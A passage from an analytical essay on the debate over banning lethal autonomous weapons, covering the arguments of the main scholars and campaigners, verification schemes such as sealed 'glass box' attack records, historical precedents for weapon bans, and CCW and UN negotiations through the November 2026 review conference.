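He also thought armed robots could become safer than soldiers. In passages reprinted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, Ackerman pointed out that soldiers' rules of engagement depend partly on things a sensor could detect, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, which he thought were worth having even if they were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers. If armed robots could reduce casualties, he argued,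 people might have a duty to develop them.

Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh replied in the same magazine within a week. They argued that a treaty can succeed if it prevents an arms race and mass production, even if the weapon can still be built. Chemists can still make nerve gas, for example, but armies no longer compete to stockpile it.

They also objected that Ackerman's comparison assumed armies would use robots in the same places, and as often, as they use soldiers. In a hypothetical case, soldiers kill a civilian by mistake in 2 attacks out of 100, and robots in 1. If robots are so cheap that the army carries out 300 attacks instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from two to three. They found it inconsistent to say that trained soldiers break the rules so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists to program their robots to follow them.

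The reply dealt well with the claim that a ban must fail because people could still build the weapon, an objection that would apply to almost every arms treaty. But it did not explain how an inspector would tell a banned drone from a legal one, which is the harder part of Ackerman's point about civilian technology. It also did not address what a careful army should do if its robots made fewer mistakes than its soldiers.

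Ackerman's arguments are hard to reconcile, because if no agreement can stop people from building armed robots, no agreement can make them build ethical ones. Kerr answered him differently, by treating the ban as a question of morality rather than of whether it would work. On that view, a country can refuse to build a weapon because it is wrong, even if others build it. This gives the country a reason to abstain but does not slow the others down.

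### Human Rights Watch's case

In December 2016, shortly before a conference of CCW states, Human Rights Watch published *Making the Case*, written with a Harvard law clinic. It defends a ban at greater length and addresses 16 objections in turn.

One objection to a ban was that commanders could use autonomous weapons only where they are plainly lawful, such as against a lone target in a desert. Human Rights Watch replied that supporters of cluster munitions had used the same example, yet armies fired those weapons into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is probably its best argument. Weapons do not always spread to riskier uses, and navies have kept the Phalanx gun as a last defence for decades. But the Phalanx is good for little else, whereas a drone that recognises vehicles or people would be useful almost anywhere.

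Its argument about accountability is easiest to follow with a case. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a bus full of civilians:

- The drone cannot be guilty, because a crime requires a mental state as well as an act.
- The commander did not order the attack on the bus. Commanders are also liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but the drone has committed no crime.
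- The programmer did not intend the attack and may not have been able to foresee it.
- The victims' families could sue, but American law generally shields the government, and also contractors who followed its specifications.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, argued that people remain responsible even if nobody controls the individual attack, because somebody decided to send the weapon. He is right about a commander who knowingly releases an unreliable drone over a town. But when everyone acts in good faith and the drone fails, there is a gap in responsibility. The law already leaves such a gap when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but autonomous weapons would widen it because more of the important decisions would happen after human involvement had ended.

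Human Rights Watch also warned that even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, and that a ruler with autonomous weapons would not need the troops' consent. Remote-controlled drones already reduce the number of people who have to obey, and autonomous ones could reduce it to a handful.

The legal argument for a ban relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch cited a 2013 American survey as evidence of public conscience. In it, 68 per cent of people with a view opposed such weapons, as did 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel. A 2015 international survey found 56 per cent opposed, but it questioned only 1,002 people from 54 countries, or about 19 per country. The military personnel's answers are more telling because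 they might have to fight beside the machines.

The weakest part of the case for a ban is the prediction that machines will probably never be able to tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military gain, because it may turn out to be wrong. Russell (2022), who wants a treaty, called the campaign's focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". The objection about accidental targeting gets weaker as recognition software improves, while the danger of a ruler with an obedient robot army grows.

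### The case for existing law

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work, but that the laws of war could regulate them. They expected weapons to become autonomous in small steps, with no obvious point at which to forbid further development. They also argued that governments likely to abuse the weapons would be the least likely to honour a treaty, and that a ban might rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians. They wanted the United States and its allies to develop common standards gradually through published policies and legal reviews.

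Schmitt distinguished between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and one that is used unlawfully. Using a drone that cannot recognise civilians would be lawful over a stretch of sea with no civilians, but unlawful over a city. He thought software could estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, and might in theory weigh the military advantage too.

Human Rights Watch objected that an attack must be proportionate when it happens, not when the weapon takes off. As with the Harpy, a judgment that was sound at launch may be out of date by the time the drone fires. Existing law could deal with this by requiring shorter flights or smaller areas, but so far it sets no limit on either.

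Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the humanitarian case for warfighting robots in August 2015 in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. He began with reasons soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and pleasure in killing. A robot feels no anger, can combine information from many sensors before it fires, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Above all, it does not have to protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can wait, even if waiting gets it destroyed.

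Arkin admitted that engineers still had to solve very hard problems, such as recognising a fighter who is wounded or surrendering. He thought a ban was premature, though he did not oppose one in principle, and suggested that campaigners ask for a moratorium while research went on.

His best point applies equally to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator is also out of danger and can hold fire at the risk of losing only the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had less reason to hurry if they had not been sitting next to what seemed to be its target. Software that recognises civilians could also warn a remote operator. Autonomous weapons therefore need to be better than remotely controlled ones, not just better than frightened infantry, and Arkin's case for that is much less clear.

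Neither side's legal arguments have much bearing on the race. Two air forces could obey every law of war, and their drones could still start a battle by reacting to each other. The physicist Mark Gubrud complained about this neglect of the race in June 2016, in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*. He thought the debate over whether robots would kill fewer people than soldiers, "assuming everything else would be the same", was endless because everything else would not be the same. He had first proposed a ban after the crew of an American warship, relying too much on a complex system under pressure, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He wanted a "bright red line" at which governments could stop the race before combat became too fast for them.

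Complicated rules can be easier for governments to accept than simple ones if they let both sides keep their weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulates how their warships behave near each other, though neither would have agreed to give up its navy. Gubrud doubted that governments unable to agree on a simple ban would ever agree on Scharre's alternative, a set of "rules of the road" for autonomous systems, but the 1972 agreement suggests they might.

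### What would an inspector look for?

A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be fairly easy to check, because they have no cockpit or seats. Gubrud and a fellow physicist, Jürgen Altmann, pointed this out in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. But many governments already had armed drones and wanted to keep them, so a ban they might accept would have to allow remote control and forbid only the machine's own decision to fire.

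The decision to attack may be a very small part of a weapon's program. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explained in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a semi-autonomous weapon may already find, track and rank its targets, then wait for a person to approve the attack. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that no such option exists. A government could also delete the forbidden version before an inspection and reinstall it the next day.

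Ryan Gariepy, a robotics executive, was the first to sign an open letter from 116 company founders in 2017. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he said he too knew of no feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit.

Newer methods of checking AI do not help much here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to monitor large-scale development, but acknowledges that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. A search for large data centres would not find a program that needs as little computing power as ALPHA.

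Cheating could also give a country an advantage quickly. If a country has 1,000 legal drones but only enough operators to approve 100 attacks an hour, it could install software the night before a war that lets all 1,000 attack in the first hour without approval. A country that secretly built extra battleships a century ago needed years, which gave its rivals time to notice and build their own. In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) reports that Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the open letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". If only honest countries obeyed the ban, the danger would be the bigger problem.

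### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking for evidence that a person gave the order. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that this is much more practical than proving that a drone cannot act alone. The scheme depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file.

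Suppose an operator orders a drone to fire at a truck at 14:03:12, and the drone fires at 14:03:20.

1. **Keys.** The operator and the responsible commander each carry a physical key that identifies them. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. **Recording.** The console stores what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. **Sealing.** When the operator gives the order, a "glass box" attached to the console records a hash of the last stretch of this data, with the time, 14:03:12. The name reflects the fact that its hardware and software are open to everyone, unlike those of a black box.
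4. **Matching.** A glass box on the drone detects the shot and notes the time, 14:03:20. The console sends it the hash straight afterwards, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. **Collection.** Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly, check the boxes and copy the hashes. The government keeps the recordings, so the inspectors learn no military secrets.
6. **Inquiry.** If somebody suspects that the drone acted alone, the organisation asks for the recording and calculates its hash again. If the government has edited the video, the codes do not match. If the order came after 14:03:20, it cannot have caused the shot.

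Automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells would be exempt if a person supervised them and there was no time for a human decision. Attacks on people would never be exempt.

By 2017 Ackerman had come close to this position. He still doubted that a complete ban was right, but called verifiable accountability "vital". Gariepy also wanted a trail leading back to the person who looked at the situation and took action. The scheme would be useful even without a ban, because an army that investigates its own mistakes needs the same records.

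### Could a determined state still cheat?

The sealed records can expose a government that alters its evidence after a suspicious attack, but they are much less effective against one that plans to cheat from the start.

The records show that somebody gave an order, but not that the person thought about it. An operator who approves a target every six seconds, as in the example of the 50 drones, would produce a perfect set of records, though an inquiry that obtained the video could see how little time each decision took. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment. That would rule out much of modern warfare, because radar operators and pilots see little that a computer has not processed.

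The design also needs a radio link at the moment of the attack. If jamming cuts the link and the drone then hits a target that its operator approved an hour earlier, the record has the same gap as if the drone had chosen the target itself. Engineers could store approvals on board in advance, but a cheat could store very broad ones.

A government could avoid the records by using unregistered drones. Gubrud and Altmann expected large-scale tests of such weapons to be hard to hide. This was reasonable in 2013, but permitted weapons now use most of the same software. An air force can openly test a drone's ability to find, follow and approach a target, and test only the last step in a simulator.

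*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that a treaty's overall chance of detecting cheating equals the chance on the cheat's safest route. Suppose a country has a 90 per cent chance of being caught if it forges records, 50 per cent if it converts registered drones, and 15 per cent if it builds unregistered ones. It will build unregistered ones, so the treaty has only a 15 per cent chance of catching it. In the two-state game, with the loss from failures set at 0.5, a chance above 25 per cent was enough to deter cheating, so this treaty would fail to deter it. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might raise that chance enough, since a secret drone force needs many people to build and maintain it.

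The most serious weakness is that the records help only after an attack. A country that switches its whole force to autonomous mode on the first day of a war may not care what inspectors conclude a year later. Gubrud thought no state would take the risk for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That was a fair description in 2014, but the benefits look less hypothetical now that several countries are buying uncrewed fighters.

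### How earlier bans fared

Verification may matter less than this suggests. Gubrud and Altmann noted that states regularly respect several bans that have no compliance measures, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers.

**Blinding lasers.** In 1995 CCW states banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. According to *Making the Case*, shared horror at these weapons was the deciding factor, even though lawyers did not agree that they were already unlawful. The ban has held, and the weapons have not been widely used in any war since. Armies also gave up little by obeying it, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot the soldier instead, and lasers that measure distances or guide bombs stayed legal.

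*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), which argued for regulation rather than a ban, records that campaigners against autonomous weapons cited the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and a network of private organisations unofficially monitors compliance. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave because, with Russia at war in Ukraine, they no longer felt safe without mines.

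An 1899 declaration against shells that spread poison gas did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. A 1925 treaty banned the use of gas, and in the Second World War Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other in battle, although both had large stocks. Each feared that the other would retaliate with gas. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate. The 1993 convention added inspectors, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. Walsh, in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, pointed to the stigma that follows such breaches as a sign that a ban can matter even when somebody breaks it.

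The chemical ban is also the best answer to Ackerman's argument about civilian technology. The chemical industry is enormous, but inspectors monitor it by keeping lists of dangerous substances and visiting the factories that make them. However, nerve gas leaves traces in soil and blood, while a drone strike leaves the same crater whether or not the drone had permission to fire.

Under a 1936 agreement that Germany accepted, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a safe place. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, and within about a year such attacks were routine. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without restriction. A submarine depends on surprise, and one that surfaced to give a warning was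 slow, fragile and an easy target for an armed merchant ship.

In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By the time they discussed renewing the ban in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign the renewal. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany promised to spare civilians from bombing. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but the British and German air forces largely avoided each other's cities until August 1940, when German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany soon began to bomb London deliberately.

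### Which precedent fits autonomous weapons?

| Weapon or practice | Could armed forces do without it? | Could others detect a breach? | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Usually, from the injuries | Yes |
| Landmines | Yes, where they felt safe | Yes | Among most members |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Yes, from traces | Mostly, where the victim could retaliate |
| Submarine attacks without warning | No | Yes, at once | No |
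| Bombing of cities | Air forces thought not | Yes, at once | For less than a year |
| Autonomous drones that hunt people | Probably, if remote control works | With difficulty | – |
| Autonomous weapons against missiles, ships and aircraft | Less and less | With difficulty | – |

Restraint on submarines and bombers collapsed even though everybody could see violations, while restraint on blinding lasers held without inspections. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a weapon's usefulness matters more than verification in deciding whether restraint lasts. If so, even a perfect glass box would solve only the problem of verification, which is the smaller one.

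Submarines are the closest match for weapons that fight other machines. The 1936 rule let navies keep submarines but restricted how they used them, as a requirement for human approval would do with drones. Such rules slow down and expose the side that obeys them. A submarine had to surface, and a remotely controlled drone has to keep a radio link that an enemy can jam. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a proposal to ban "human-independent use". That ban would have the same weakness, because it would leave the weapons in service and rely on commanders to use them in the slower way.

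In 1940, a navigational error led German aircraft to bomb London, which helped to end a limit on bombing cities that both governments had reasons to keep. Autonomous weapons would make such errors more likely. They would also make them harder to explain, because neither side could easily show that its machine had malfunctioned.

Drones that hunt individual people are more like landmines or blinding lasers, in that they are horrible and armies have other ways to attack infantry. But the landmine comparison also suggests that countries expecting an invasion would be reluctant to accept a ban. Jamming gives armies another reason to resist one, because it makes remote control unreliable where the fighting is heaviest. A ban would have been easiest in 2016, when few armies had such drones. Human Rights Watch was right that it is easier to give up a weapon before armies depend on it.

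### Narrower bans

Because the case for restraint differs so much by weapon, some campaigners have asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and rules for the rest. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS 12 May* (2025), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued that no algorithm can recognise a human being as a human being, and that biased data would put marginalised groups at greater risk. It also wanted to ban systems that people cannot properly control.

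This narrower ban has a firmer legal basis than a general one. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, points out that attackers must spare anyone who is unconscious, wounded or clearly trying to surrender, and must do everything feasible to check. These protections cover a tank's crew but not the tank itself. A machine that attacks people must therefore recognise signs of surrender, such as a raised hand or a dropped rifle, every time. The American directive already treats people as a special case in its exemption for supervised defences.

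Russell worries more about the number of weapons than about the mistakes they might make. A few people could release thousands of small drones, each with just enough explosive to kill one person, and use them as weapons of mass destruction. A drone with a few grams of explosive is useless against a tank or a ship, so a treaty could ban armed autonomous drones below a certain size, a limit that inspectors could measure without examining the drones' software. This ban would not protect people from larger drones that attack vehicles, and a government could claim that a drone targets rifles or telephones, not the people holding them.

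As of 2026, no treaty contains such a ban. On 12 November, a week before another CCW Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) was still calling for decisive action.

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, where few people want to automate the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had promised to keep that decision under human control, and China joined them in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the promise. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a first strike loses almost nothing by keeping it. Even Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, is generally believed to have left the final step to officers in a bunker.

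These are political statements, with no inspections or penalties. They also cover the order to launch more clearly than the information behind it. In 1983 the Soviet computer could not fire anything, but Stanislav Petrov still had to decide whether to believe its warning. A president with ten minutes to decide and an AI system's summary of the radar data would fully control the launch, but might have no independent way to tell whether the attack was real.

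## What have governments agreed at the United Nations?

After 13 years of talks, governments have agreed on eleven non-binding principles, a draft text and two more years of drafting. They have not agreed on any binding rule for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 members of the CCW, the weapons treaty under which they meet, put off deciding whether there should be one. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them, and both Russia and the United States opposed a treaty. The consensus rule explains most of the delay, but much less of the major powers' freedom to build the weapons, because they could have refused to join a treaty that other countries adopted.

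### The meeting of April 2016

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in November 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Wareham, the ban campaign's coordinator, says attendance rose from 87 countries to 90 and then 94. CCW members had agreed that they could recommend further work at the April 2016 meeting.

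By the end of that meeting, 14 states supported a ban. Pakistan had been the first to call for one and was the only nuclear power among them. None of the 14 was a leading arms producer. Egypt had signed the CCW but not ratified it, and Ghana and Zimbabwe had not joined, so those three had no vote on its decisions.

Most of the militarily advanced countries said that LAWS did not exist yet and that it was too early to ban them. Egypt agreed that they did not exist, but asked why, in that case, it was so difficult to ban them in advance, and why countries without such weapons needed national policies on them. The first question was a good one, since a government gives up nothing today by banning a weapon it does not have. The countries that refused a ban presumably thought they might want the weapon later, or at least did not know what they would be giving up.

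Security was the last of the five topics discussed that week. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian expert, warned of arms races, higher military spending, and weapons that could fail because of jamming, hacking or bad design. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka argued that earlier prohibitions had prevented arms races. Eneken Tikk-Ringas of Estonia pointed out that advanced weapons are an important part of deterrence. Collin Koh of Singapore, who spoke about the seas around Asia, thought autonomous systems would be too expensive for most countries.

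India said it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if lethal autonomous weapons systems were used in a conflict between similar armed forces. It had good reason to worry, because it has fought several wars with Pakistan and both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked whether the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was paying enough attention to security.

Security was probably not the main concern of delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Only Canada, China, India and Pakistan spoke in the two discussions of security, whereas 22 governments spoke in a single morning about legal reviews of weapons. The CCW is part of the laws of war, so its delegates naturally ask whether an army can use a weapon lawfully. They spent little time on whether two countries' weapons might trigger each other.

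The recommendations were the hardest part to negotiate. The chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, needed four drafts and more than four hours of private consultations. The agreed phrase, "appropriate human involvement", took "appropriate" from the American wording but used "involvement" instead of the campaigners' "control" or the Americans' "judgment". Biontino called it a "rapprochement" between the two.

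States also recommended that the next conference "may decide to establish" a group of experts to agree on "possible recommendations on options". Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, called this an "unambitious mandate" that did not match the pace of the technology. At most, the group would produce a list of suggestions. But its topics included the risk of an arms race, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and whether the weapons would make countries quicker to go to war.

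### Russia abstains

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years, and the Fifth Review Conference took up the recommendation in December 2016. Wareham reported afterwards that every government except Russia that spoke about the weapons supported the group of experts. Russia held out until the conference's president was about to announce the decision. The Russian delegate then said that formal talks would be "premature" and add little, but that Russia would abstain rather than block them.

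The delegate said that Russia did not traditionally block arms control discussions that "do not in a direct fashion undermine" its military defence capacity. This signalled that Russia would let diplomats discuss the weapons but would veto any attempt to take them away.

Decision 1 in the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), named the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair, and scheduled ten days of meetings for 2017. In April 2016, many delegations had wanted about six weeks over two years. The first session could take place in April 2017 only if members met the financial conditions by 1 March. They did not, the fallback session in August was not held either, and the group met for just five days that year.

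Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela came out in support of a ban during the conference, bringing the total to 19. Twelve of the 19 were in Latin America, where few countries expected to build such weapons or to face them. A ban was therefore easy for them to support, though their arguments may still be right.

### What each power wanted

The United States had the most to lose from a treaty because it led in much of the technology. It argued that autonomy could make weapons more precise and reduce civilian casualties. It offered a non-binding guide to legal reviews, which would have changed almost nothing for the United States because it already carried out such reviews.

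Russia did not welcome a ban on AI weapons, even though one could have removed the United States' advantage over Russia and China. Russia may have doubted that the United States would obey a ban, or wanted the chance to catch up. By staying in the talks and slowing them down, it avoided new rules without walking out.

China was more ambiguous. In April 2016 it repeated an earlier proposal to ban "certain evil weapons" in advance, but did not say which. Two years later it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that kept learning by themselves. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China, like Britain, could oppose fully autonomous weapons as it defined them without giving up any weapon it was likely to build.

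Israel, which was already exporting the Harpy, said LAWS might have military and humanitarian advantages. Britain and France thought existing law was enough for now. Acheson accused Britain, Israel, Japan and Russia of treating the weapons as a distant prospect.

India and Pakistan both feared an unstable crisis but drew different conclusions. A ban would have helped Pakistan, whose defence budget and technology industry are much smaller than India's. India wanted a balance between prevention and regulation, and has long distrusted treaties that let advanced countries keep what others may not acquire.

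### Principles, votes and a working text

In 2019 CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles. The most important are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Members also agreed that the weapons should undergo legal reviews and be protected against hackers and terrorists, and that they should not be treated as if they were human.

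The principles gave later negotiators a common starting point, but they do not ban any weapon or set a minimum level of human control. Under one of them, people and machines can work together in "various forms" and at various stages of a weapon's life, which is close to the American position. A government could field the radar-hunting drone described earlier and plausibly claim to be following all eleven principles.

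Supporters of a treaty then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The First Committee includes every UN member and votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the first but against the one in 2025.

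These large majorities voted for resolutions that asked for very little. The first requested a report on governments' views, and the second arranged two days of consultations in New York. A government could vote for them and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did in 2023. So although the votes strongly suggest that most countries are worried, they are a poor guide to how many would sign a treaty.

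In October 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, and the Red Cross urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A month later the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. In diplomacy an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the word.

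The talks produced a working text, which the chair revised after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is progress since 2016, because the wording appears to cover the Harpy, which Britain's definition did not. But the agreement was provisional, because the group would not treat any part of the text as settled until it had agreed on the whole.

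The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister called it an important step, while campaigners complained that leading countries were stalling, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The ICRC (2026) wanted to keep the existing elements and add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which would exclude bridges and anything else that is a military objective only at certain times. Under these rules, navies could keep the Phalanx and armies could probably keep the Harpy, but nobody could arm the Cape Cod drone and let it hunt for gunmen on its own.

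### The Seventh Review Conference

Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Of these seven, only Mexico and Panama had been among the 19 supporters of a ban ten years earlier, so support for a treaty had spread well beyond its first backers.

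The conference began on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally to get around its veto. Two EU diplomats also told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules.

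Most of the countries that resisted had hardly moved in ten years:

| Government | In 2016 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding guide to good practice | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Russia | Formal talks are premature | Existing law already covers the weapons |
| Britain | No ban needed if governments check that their weapons are lawful | Resisted binding rules |
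| Israel | No ban, but a "step-by-step approach" | Resisted binding rules |
| Turkey | Existing law is enough | Resisted binding rules |
| France | Too early to discuss a ban | A text with binding and non-binding parts |

France had moved furthest. Germany, which had chaired the talks in 2015 and 2016, supported an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol.

At 4.30 on Saturday morning the negotiators announced a compromise under which the GGE will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site JURIST. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

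Their fear was reasonable, because the GGE's mandate ran out in 2026 and the formal talks would have stopped without a new decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore needed an agreement that week. Russia did not, so it could wait while the others reduced their demands, which gave it more bargaining power than the veto alone.

The presiding Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark complained that states had only agreed to talk "for the 14th year". A diplomat at the talks told Reuters that the military powers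 had put up many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Thöni has a point about the wording, since each mandate has been stronger than the last. In 2016 the group's job was to explore options, in 2023 it was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to draft the instrument itself. But no mandate has obliged any government to accept a limit on its weapons, and Russia can use its veto again in 2028.

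Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Being open to negotiations is a much smaller commitment than supporting a ban, so the figure can't be compared with the 14 and 19 from 2016. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

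### Diplomats, weapons and the veto

The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 lasted 14 days in total, and the GGE met for 10 days in 2026. The annual meeting of CCW members in 2025 took 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks.

Over the same decade, American engineers moved from ALPHA, which flew fighters in a simulator, to uncrewed fighters that the Air Force has ordered into production. The Vengeance fired its first missile in the same month that the diplomats extended their talks by two years. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. Guterres and the Red Cross had warned in August that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

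Even a successful draft would take effect slowly. A CCW protocol binds only the countries that join it, and it enters into force six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound. If members adopted one in November 2028 and 20 of them accepted it the same day, it would apply from May 2029. Developers of cheap drones could update their software dozens of times before then.

The veto is a large part of why treaty negotiations did not start in November. With majority voting, the 98 states could probably have started them then, and perhaps years earlier.

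Majority voting would not have bound Russia, the United States or Israel to a treaty they rejected, so it would have done little to slow the countries that build the most advanced weapons. It would have mattered more for countries that buy weapons or are only starting to develop them, many of which might have joined.

The veto doesn't explain the slow progress in the General Assembly either. Supporters had more than 150 votes three years in a row and could have tried to launch treaty negotiations, but they asked for reports and consultations instead. Many evidently preferred a slow process that included the military powers to a faster one without them. Some may also have voted for the resolutions because so little would follow. The majority therefore chose the rest of the delay, though it had good reasons.

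### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can still negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Mexico said at the April 2016 meeting that negotiations did not have to take place in the CCW, and the meeting's recommendations left room for talks in other forums. Pakistan mentioned the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, but that also works by consensus and has been deadlocked most of the time since the 1990s.

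The General Assembly is more promising because it can adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

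The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging example. In 2017, 122 states adopted it at a UN conference, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do somewhat better, because many countries that could build or buy them have not yet decided to. Its members could refuse to make, import or host the weapons, which would shrink the market and might embarrass countries that stayed out. But it would not assure the United States, Russia or China that the other two were not building them.

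The new mandate makes such a treaty harder to start before 2028. A hesitant government can now say that the GGE should finish its work first, and a rival process would need the same diplomats. Campaigners expect the weapons to spread in the meantime. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are already easy to buy or build, even for individuals and criminal groups.

Supporters could still use the two years to prepare. They could agree among themselves on a narrow treaty, such as one banning only weapons that target people, offer it to the CCW in 2028, and take it to the General Assembly if Russia blocked it. That would give the military powers a reason to bargain, if they cared about other countries signing a treaty without them.

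## What have wars since 2016 shown about human control?

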